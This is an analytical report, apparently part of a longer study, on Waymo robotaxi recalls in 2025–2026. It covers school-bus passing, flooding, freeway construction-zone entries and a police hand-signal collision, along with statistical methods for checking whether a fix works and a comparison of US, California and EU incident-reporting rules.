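Some details suggest that cars also had trouble recognising a bus's signals. Waymo said that in the filmed Atlanta case the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. In some of the Austin videos that the local station KXAN reviewed, cars drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and then halted abruptly beside the bus. These cars seem to have detected the signals late, rather than stopping properly and then moving to clear the way. In December Waymo went to Austin to record the district's buses under various light patterns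 and conditions. Its engineers would have had little need for those recordings if the only fault had been in how the software judged whether the car was in the way.

The hotfix release also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe. It may therefore have addressed several causes. But the recall named only one, so outsiders could check the remedy only against that cause.

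NHTSA had begun asking broader questions before the recall. On 24 November, the director of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In a formal request on 3 December, NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, how Waymo had learned of each incident, and what process could lead it to ground or restrict the fleet. It also asked what criteria a remote assistant had to apply before letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

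The agency can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer such a request properly. The violations themselves cost Waymo little, with Atlanta police mailing it six notices of $1,000 each.

### Why Waymo kept driving

Austin's schools wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day that included both rush hours. Waymo refused. At a November meeting, its representatives at first rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the software changes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

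Waymo's reasons included that no car had hit anyone and that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while a car drove past a bus. It also said that in the incidents the district identified, cars had gone forward cautiously with nobody in their path. This can be true even of the car that set off with a student in the road, because the student had already crossed in front of it and was in another lane. But the law is meant to protect the next child who may step out from behind the bus, where no sensor can detect them.

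Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard, since Austin's school district issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses in roughly the same months that Waymo received 24.

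Those figures make Waymo's share about 1 in 290. The company's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 1 in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo has said its fleet meets "thousands" of school buses a week across the country, which is too vague to show whether they did in one city. NHTSA asked for the exact number.

Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas the Waymos, he told The Texas Tribune, "were not learning". The 98% is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. If 7,000 citations fell at random on 700,000 drivers, more than 99% of those cited would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. Most people rarely meet a school bus, while Waymo's cars share the same software and meet many. The district's complaint is still partly fair, because a company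 that can correct every car at once ought to be able to stop repeating a mistake faster than thousands of separate drivers can.

The best argument for continuing to drive during school hours is that many passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. A pause would then have helped only if Waymo's cars were worse at stopping for school buses than the cars that replaced them. Waymo could have supported this argument with the rates of violations per encounter for its own cars and for human drivers, but it reported the conclusion without the rates. The district therefore had a list of violations by a company that had already said the problem was solved, and it was reasonable to ask Waymo to wait for proof. A pause from 20 November to mid-January would have prevented up to six violations in Austin.

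### "No"

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three cars overtook the bus in the next lane.

The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence in its preliminary report and counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of them driven by humans.

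The fault named in the recall seems to have played no part. The car stopped, stayed stopped and requested help when its software was uncertain, as its designers presumably intended. It then acted on a wrong answer. The result for the students was the same as in October, when a car moved off because of a mistaken prediction.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have misread it. The other cars driving by could also have made it look as if the bus's signals were off.

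Whatever the reason, a stricter rule for acting on assistants' answers could have prevented the violation. One assistant's "No" should not be enough to release a car that has already stopped for a suspected school bus, because a wrong "No" may send the car through a group of children, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait an extra minute. The car could wait until the bus moves or a second assistant agrees.

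Even rare mistakes by remote assistants add up in a large fleet. Suppose Waymo's cars refer 500 school-bus encounters a week to assistants, who wrongly release one car in 1,000. A car would then pass a stopped bus about every two weeks, however good the driving software became. If two assistants had to agree and their mistakes were independent, it would happen about once in 38 years. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

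### The federal investigations

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. It is examining the East Oltorf Street incident along with the others in Austin, and intends to recommend ways to prevent them. CBS News reported that the work could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. On the day the investigation opened, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. No school bus appears to have been involved, and NHTSA is investigating that collision separately, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

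NHTSA opened its recall query into the school-bus remedy on 6 November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the fleet. NHTSA wants to assess the remedy and find out what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the remedy fell short, the agency could press for a new or wider recall.

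The districts' own figures do not show that most incidents came after the update. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 violations before Waymo completed it. Austin then recorded six more, and Atlanta's total had risen from six to nine by late January. For most incidents to have come after the update, NHTSA must have had many reports that these counts leave out, probably including some from Waymo. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

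The update did not solve the problem, but it may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo had driven roughly 140 million driverless miles by mid-November 2025 and has probably driven about 200 million since. If its cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per mile, nearly 60% of the incidents would have come after the update.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is good evidence of progress. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the reply, and at the old average of 1.5 citations a week, Waymo would have received about 30. With none in 20 weeks, the 3/N rule gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. Cars were still passing buses in January, so changes that Waymo made after the recall probably account for much of the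 improvement.

Citations are an incomplete measure, though. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one. Under Atlanta police policy, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law must write a report rather than a citation, because the courts cannot process the citation. Notices based on bus cameras still go out by mail, but a district without cameras would seldom catch a car. Waymo could give a more convincing answer by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

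### How to check a fix

That comparison requires a target. Suppose Waymo wants to show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000. By the 3/N rule, its cars would need to encounter 30,000 stopped buses without a failure. If "thousands" of encounters a week means 5,000, that would take six weeks of school.

The check can still succeed after one failure, but it takes longer because a larger number replaces the 3 in the rule.

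| Failures seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Weeks at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 9½ |
| 2 | 63,000 | 12½ |
| 6 | 118,000 | 24 |

A repair that meets the target can also fail the check. If the true failure rate were one in 20,000 encounters, half the target, the fleet would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. Engineers will probably need a longer run, or to aim for a much lower rate than the one they have to prove.

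When the Safety Board met on 2 December, the whole fleet had been running the new software for 15 days, including the Thanksgiving holiday. In that time, it could have encountered stopped school buses at most 10,000 times. Even if there had been no violations, that would have shown only that the violation rate was below about three in 10,000 encounters, and Austin had already issued another citation.

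The same data could easily have supported Peña's claim about human drivers. If people illegally pass one in every 100 stopped buses they meet, 300 encounters without a failure would be enough to show that the cars do better, and a fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses a week has that many encounters in less than a day. Waymo could therefore be right that its cars were better than human drivers, and the school district could also be right that they weren't fixed.

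Waymo's engineers need to count it as a failure whenever a car goes past an extended stop arm, whether the cause is the prediction software, the cameras or a person in Michigan. If they had searched only for cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, they would have missed the car on East Oltorf Street.

Operators also need to know how many failures their monitoring misses. If it detects only half, 30,000 encounters with no recorded failure show that the failure rate is below two in 10,000, rather than below one in 10,000. Waymo could measure its detection rate by taking the violations that the Austin school district's cameras recorded and counting how many its own monitoring had found without help.

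Easy encounters can make a repair look better than it is. A car behind a stopped bus on a narrow street may have no room to pass, while a car facing one across four lanes can keep driving. If only one encounter in ten resembles those in which cars used to fail, 30,000 encounters include 3,000 useful ones. Engineers should set a separate target for those. They can also replay the old incidents with the new software before releasing it, which tests the known failures directly but not new ones. After any later release that changes how cars behave around buses, engineers have to restart at least part of the count.

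Comparing old and new software during a staged update would have produced too little data in this case. The fleet would have met about 8,600 stopped buses between 5 and 17 November. If half of those encounters involved old software that failed once in 2,500, the expected number of failures was 1.7, and there was an 18% chance of none. A perfect record for the updated cars over those 12 days would therefore have been weak evidence that the update worked.

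By the end of January, after about eight weeks of school, the fleet would have encountered about 40,000 stopped buses since the update. At the target rate of one failure in 10,000, Waymo should have expected about four violations nationwide. Cameras in Austin and Atlanta alone had recorded about nine. If the fleet had been meeting the target, there would have been only a 2% chance of nine or more violations. On these assumptions, Waymo could have known more than nine months before NHTSA opened its recall query that the repair fell short of the target.

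## Waymo in flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2026

When its cars were passing stopped school buses, Waymo kept them on the road while engineers repaired the software. But when the cars had trouble with floods and closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, the company restricted where they could drive before the repairs were finished. Only some of those restrictions kept the cars away from the hazards.

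### Floods in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into deep water in San Antonio, Texas. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. On 24 April it decided on a recall, numbered 26E026.

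A single event with nobody on board led to the recall. Waymo did not explain why the car had slowed for the water without stopping, and it left the cause field on the recall form blank. NHTSA replied on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo would have to amend its report to describe a remedy.

As an interim measure, Waymo relied on predicting where and when roads would flood. When a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May, a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the city's newspaper, got stuck three times, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About fifteen minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed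 and sat there for five to ten minutes. Under a bridge it then took the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through more easily in the next lane. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Elsewhere in the city an empty Waymo got stuck and had to be recovered.

Waymo explained in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* that the flood arrived before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before the company's own triggers had taken effect. The restriction had therefore not yet begun. If warnings came in time for 80% of the floods a fleet would otherwise meet, a fleet five times as large would still meet as many floods as the original fleet did without the restriction. FOX 5 also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no forecast covers, and got no answer.

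Better forecasts might not have been enough in Atlanta. Waymo had only the San Antonio event to go on when it wrote its recall and restriction, and it focused both on "higher-speed" roads because that car had been on one. A church car park is not a higher-speed road, and some of the Atlanta streets may not have been either.

After Atlanta, the company took the blunter approach of pausing its whole service in six southern cities, though service resumed in some within days. In San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and put fewer cars on the road, then stopped the service at about 11 a.m. after cars had stalled on flooded streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One of the cars blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

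Running fewer cars reduces encounters with floodwater but doesn't change how each car responds to it. A car that blocked a junction may have been right to stop if it was at the edge of deep water, where the San Antonio car failed to stop, but not if it had stalled in the water.

### Thirteen cars in construction zones

By the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee had already begun a series of meetings about Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures, as the company told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

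Four weeks later, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The April restriction did not keep them out, and Waymo has not said when it ended or whether it ever applied outside Phoenix.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger, Elliot Slade, described a ride that month through a Bay Area construction zone. Slade saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and then felt the car speed up. He told his fiancée they were going to die. Police chased the car until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Because the car hit nothing, the trip counts as safe miles in Waymo's crash statistics.

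Waymo had already had trouble with cones near a freeway in April 2024, when one of its cars pulled over in a coned-off area by a ramp to Highway 101. Five other Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closed road, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo said the first car had chosen the spot as a safe place to stop, so this was a different mistake from driving at speed past a work crew. The incident was still early evidence that when one car enters a closure, others may soon do the same.

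On 19 May 2026, the day after the seven Bay Area events, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and fixed the root causes. Waymo paused freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. On 8 June, Waymo decided to issue recall 26E035, which covered 3,871 cars.

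The pause lasted about five weeks. Waymo had listed 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days up to 18 May, so at that rate the pause prevented about a dozen more. The number may be higher, because the committee also considered "other events" that Waymo did not describe.

### The June remedy

When Waymo first reported the recall to NHTSA in June, it promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". It was more specific in the amended report of 2 July. The new software had to do four things:

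- recognise freeway construction zones more reliably;
- give construction zones more weight against other hazards on the freeway;
- slow down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone;
- respond better to emergency vehicles in that same situation.

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered the zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A car on a freeway constantly weighs one danger against another, such as a vehicle merging from the right or slow traffic ahead. If it gives a row of cones too little weight, it may treat the gap between two cones as a good way to avoid another hazard.

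Waymo also improved how its staff identify planned closures and keep cars out of them, and it let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one.

Slowing down and calling for help are sensible backups, but neither works if the car fails to recognise the zone at all.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Engadget did not report the return until 29 July, in Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo may have spent the first month driving without passengers or on only a few roads, but it did not say so in its report to NHTSA.

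### The return in October and November

From 1 October to 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones. Waymo disclosed this in its filing for a new recall, 26E086. Reuters covered the recall in a story that Boursorama published in French as *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 events.

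On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, citing two incidents. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The patrol was clearing debris, and several officers had to block the Waymo with their cars before it stayed behind them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). A video of the scene spread widely online.

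The dates in the public accounts don't quite match. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman put the Burlingame incident on 5 November and the one with the highway patrol on 6 November. According to Waymo's filing, three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Most likely there were two groups of three, with the earlier one among the eight events that led Waymo to narrow its freeway driving on the 6th. If the Burlingame incident happened on the 9th, the narrower restriction failed there. The DMV did say that the November incidents came despite a prior restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

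The order has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department made the order public on 17 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Two days later Waymo filed the recall, which covered 4,488 cars, including sixth-generation ones that the June recall had left out. Waymo still had no repair on 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

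### Why some restrictions held

Waymo restricted its cars at least five times in these two cases. Where outsiders can check the timing, it reacted quickly, usually within a day of the event or group of events that prompted the restriction. The restrictions differed much more in how much Waymo had to know for them to work than in how quickly it imposed them.

| Restriction | What Waymo had to know | What happened next |
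|---|---|---|
| 20 April: avoid fast roads likely to flood | Where and when it would flood | Cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May |
| After the Phoenix events: limits on freeway driving | Not disclosed | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| 19 May: freeway trips paused | Which roads are freeways | No reported entries until freeway driving resumed |
| 6 November: less exposure to closed freeway lanes | Probably where crews would close lanes | Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
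| Mid-November: freeway trips paused | Which roads are freeways | No reported entries by 30 November |

A company can use a map to keep its cars off freeways entirely, even if the cars can't recognize lane closures. To keep them out of closed lanes only, it needs an accurate list of closures, which can become outdated when crews start late, move a closure or set one up in an emergency. Waymo has not described how the restriction of 6 November worked. If it relied on such a list, three missing or outdated entries would be enough to explain what happened with the three cars on 9 November, or just one if they all used the same stretch of road.

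Narrow restrictions are attractive because they disrupt service less. Without freeways, a robotaxi has to take different and often longer routes, which can affect the fare, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out. That is a good reason to narrow a broad restriction once engineers understand the fault, but it doesn't justify starting with a narrow one, because at first nobody knows how far the problem extends. In November Waymo had some grounds for thinking it knew, because it had been working on closures since April, but eight new events should have made it less sure.

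As soon as one car enters a closure, the operator can also close only that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet, which requires no forecast or list. The entries came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. If each group went into a single closure, and the cars arrived far enough apart for the warning to reach them, this would have prevented all but the first entry in each group, or 12 of the 24 entries that Waymo has disclosed. Some of Waymo's June changes may have been meant to do this, but if so they did not stop the group on 9 November.

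This only works if the company immediately notices the first time a car enters a construction zone, and a car that doesn't recognise the zone won't report it. The police and the road crew will notice, but the California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident on Interstate 280, according to Freedom Bunker.

### The recall that began with a collision

On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another, 26E087, also covering 4,488 cars. This one followed a collision on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's view. The junction looked clear, so the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

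On this account, the car obeyed the officer's signal only while it could see the officer. A human driver would assume the instruction still applied. Uber's software made a comparable mistake in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

Waymo began releasing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the collision. It had started updating the freeway software only 29 days after the Bay Area events, which hurt nobody, so actual harm did not lead to a faster repair. The slower repair may have been harder, since the software has to determine who is directing traffic, what each gesture means and how long it applies. The recall came after the update partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle such situations.

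Neither Reuters nor AutoSpies reports that Waymo restricted its cars during those 26 weeks. Restricting them by map would have been difficult because officers direct traffic after crashes, at big events and when signals fail, often in places nobody could list in advance. Waymo could have restricted the cars' behavior instead, for example by making any car that had stopped for an officer wait for a remote assistant's approval before moving. This would cause little disruption if such encounters are rare, although assistants also make mistakes, as one did with the school bus on East Oltorf Street.

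Someone who read only crash reports could have found the hand-signal fault, but would not have learned of any of the 24 freeway entries.

### A good average and an imminent hazard

Waymo answers criticism of these events partly by citing its overall safety record. When it recalled its cars in June, it reported 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. By autumn it put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, Rivers reported. The DMV, however, found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering places where people were working.

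These statements don't contradict each other. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet drove roughly 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. At the Phoenix rates, it would have had about 13 injury crashes over that distance, against 44 for human drivers. If each of the 11 cars in closed lanes had also injured someone, which would be about one freeway injury crash every four days, the total would have been 24, and Waymo could still have reported 45% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

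At NHTSA's estimated fatality rate for the first half of 2026, average American drivers would kill 0.22 people in 22 million miles. If more than one in 50 of the entries into closed lanes ended in a death, the fleet would be deadlier than the average driver even if it caused no deaths anywhere else.

Nobody knows whether a car that enters a closed freeway lane has more or less than a one in 50 chance of a collision. Waymo has disclosed 24 entries in 2026 and no collisions. By the 3/N rule, the chance is probably below one in eight, but the actual upper limit is higher because cars that enter the same closure on the same night are not independent tests. There may have been no collisions because the crew was at the far end of the site each time.

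Most of the 271 million miles behind the average must also have been on city streets, because Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025 and stopped for weeks in the spring. A low crash rate at junctions is weak evidence of how safely the cars drive at 60 mph beside a line of cones.

The number of crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate is the more useful figure for someone choosing how to get home, but a road worker has more reason to care how many of the cars drive through a work zone in a year, which can rise while the crash rate falls.

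The order could still do more harm than good. Suppose that a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways, that the passengers on those miles all switched to human drivers, and that the difference in crash rates between Waymo and human drivers was as large on freeways as it is in Phoenix overall. Over 40 days, those passengers would be involved in about three extra injury crashes. Even if the chance of a collision were one in eight, the upper limit above, the order would prevent fewer than one and a half.

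The assumptions favour Waymo, though. Many passengers will take a Waymo on ordinary streets instead. Freeways have no crossings or traffic lights, so human drivers probably injure fewer people per mile there, which leaves Waymo less room to improve on them. A car that hits a pedestrian at freeway speed is also much more likely to kill someone than one that bumps another car at a junction, and counting each as one injury crash ignores that difference. The order still looks justified, mainly because it was narrow. The DMV closed the roads on which Waymo had already failed twice to fix the same behaviour, and let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, where nearly all the evidence of its safety comes from.

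Waymo's own conduct supports that view. It also stopped driving on freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas, though nobody had ordered it to, which suggests it did not consider its overall record a sufficient answer.

### A cause or a set of examples

Waymo's June software update may have improved its cars' behaviour only at the kinds of closure they had already met. The strongest evidence is how closely the update followed the spring events. Waymo had seen cars ignore ramp signs and drive between cones, and it taught them to recognise construction zones. But on Interstate 280, police cars closed the lanes by driving slowly across them, without cones or work signs. The update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it probably did not cover the highway patrol's traffic break.

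The hand-signal update, which Waymo finished on the day of that incident, probably did not cover it either, because that recall dealt with officers controlling traffic at junctions. A car could have both updates and still lack a general ability to recognize that someone with authority had closed the road ahead, whether with a sign, cones, a hand signal or a moving car. In November Waymo described its new recall as concerning "closed freeway lanes", a wider category than the "freeway construction zones" of June. This suggests that its engineers had come to see the earlier category as too narrow.

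That explanation does not cover everything. The cars that entered lanes on 9 November passed cones at a work site, which is exactly what the June software was supposed to handle. Other explanations fit those events at least as well:

- The repair may have worked at first, until a later software release undid part of it. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a release that was meant to improve something else. The company counts the recent events from 1 October and has not said why it starts there.
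- The sixth-generation cars, which were not in the June recall, may account for some of the events. They use different sensors, and the software may recognise cones less well through them.
- The June software may have made each encounter with a closure safer while the number of encounters grew. Waymo had added more than 600 cars since June, and in August it expanded its service area in California.

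Waymo could distinguish these possibilities quite easily by replaying the 13 spring events in a simulator with the software its cars ran in October. If that software also drives through the cones, either the June repair never worked or a later release damaged it, and running the June software on the same scenes would show which. If the October software handles the old scenes well and fails only in new ones, the repair fixed those particular scenes but not the general problem. Waymo can also compare the two generations of cars and count how many closed lanes they passed correctly. It has published none of these results.

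The June form also omits several basic facts about the events. Waymo left the space for the cause blank, even in the amended version. Elsewhere in the document it named two faults, joined by "and/or", without saying which affected which car. The distinction matters because engineers have to change how a car makes decisions if it detects the cones and drives between them, but how it perceives the road if it doesn't detect a construction zone at all. Waymo prudently changed both, but outsiders cannot tell which change failed. Neither version says how fast the cars were going, how close they came to workers or how many had passengers.

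The DMV has asked for a broader demonstration than the one Waymo gave in June, because it wants evidence about emergency vehicles and other situations as well as construction zones. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, who can take over when a car heads for the cones. Most freeway miles contain no closure, so Waymo could collect this evidence faster by sending test cars to roadworks. If 50 cars each passed ten closures a night, they would pass 3,000 in six nights, enough for a first check that they fail at fewer than one in a thousand. Those closures should include lanes blocked by barrels, barriers and slow-moving patrol cars, as well as the cones Waymo has already trained its cars on.

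## Reporting rules: which events regulators require operators to disclose

The public knows that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times in 2026 mainly because Waymo listed the events in its recall filings. Federal rules did not require the company to report each one as it happened. A manufacturer must file for a recall only once it decides its vehicles have a safety defect. If Waymo had decided otherwise, most of those events might have stayed private.

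Some other rules go further. The table compares them by whether a company would have to report a dangerous event in which nobody crashed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a company report a dangerous event without a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | In force | No |
| US recall law | In force | Only after it decides there is a safety defect |
| California, test cars | In force | Yes, for listed events such as system failures |
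| California, cars in commercial service | In force | Yes, for some events, such as cars that get stuck and violations that police write up |
| EU rules on fully automated vehicles | In force | Yes, mostly in a yearly report |
| UN rule on automated lane keeping | In force in countries that apply it | Yes, if the event is critical or exposes a gap in safety |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, with detailed duties still to come | Probably |

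### The federal order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The latest version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires about a hundred named companies to report certain crashes if the automated driving system (ADS) was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed towing. It has until the middle of the following month to report lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, it must report only if its own car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

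NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An operator may have to report a crash even if its robotaxi didn't hit anything. For example, if the robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the operator must file a report. The operator doesn't have to report the same braking if the driver swerves and misses the lamp post.

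None of the school-bus violations or freeway entries described so far was a crash by this definition. The car that floodwater carried into a San Antonio creek is harder to classify, because the definition requires an impact with a road user or property, and floodwater isn't clearly either.

NHTSA can still act on events that don't involve a crash. It opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report, and anyone who witnesses a problem can file a complaint, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. On 8 July 2026 the agency wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. No rule made companies report these events,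 so NHTSA had to rely on witnesses, volunteers and its own requests for information to document them.

NHTSA could have widened the order in 2026, when it needed approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. It received 14 comments, mostly from supporters of the order who wanted changes, and some commenters addressed the definition of a crash. NHTSA kept the order as it was, arguing in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it had balanced its need for safety information against the burden on companies.

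In June NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary safety and transparency programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The federal position may still change, because in July the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems, national data-sharing and a pilot programme with the power to override state laws. If Congress wrote that power broadly, it could weaken California's rules.

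### California's disengagement reports

California's testing rules, which took effect in 2014, required companies to report some events even when no crash occurred. Once a year, companies had to report disengagements, which were occasions when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over.

Disengagement counts misled people because each company decided which takeovers were necessary for safety. In its first report, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. It added that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. A company with the same cars but a broader standard could have reported ten times as many disengagements.

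Journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. It appeared to have overtaken Waymo, which reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000. Even if the two companies had counted disengagements the same way, six events are too few to support the ranking. The 95% confidence interval for Baidu's rate runs from one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000, which includes Waymo's rate.

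The ranking also rewarded the wrong behaviour, because a company looked better if its test drivers waited to see whether the car would cope instead of taking over early as a precaution. The California DMV put the reporting duty in its testing rules, so it did not apply to commercial service, where driverless cars had no test driver to take over anyway.

### California's 2026 rules

The California DMV replaced disengagement reports on 28 April 2026 with measures that include system failures, hard braking, immobilisations (cars that get stuck) and miles driven (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

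The California DMV requires a company that tests with someone at the wheel to file a monthly report of every time the driver took over because of a system failure. The report must give the time, coordinates and cause of each takeover in language a non-technical person can understand. The company must include a takeover even if a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine without it. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, around the end of August.

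Companies still have to decide what counts as a system failure. If a car misreads a school bus's lights and the test driver brakes, every component may have worked as designed. The DMV's list of causes includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the agency wants such cases reported. But a company that preferred not to report them could interpret "system failure" more narrowly.

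Once cars are in commercial service, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies. Operators of driverless cars must report immobilisations every quarter. Companies with Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over when asked, report takeovers caused by system failures. Both must also report their mileage, so if the DMV publishes these figures, outsiders will be able to calculate how often these events occur per mile, which federal data don't allow.

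A company applying for its first commercial permit must also list its hard-braking events from the previous 12 months and describe its safety case. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review the safety case.

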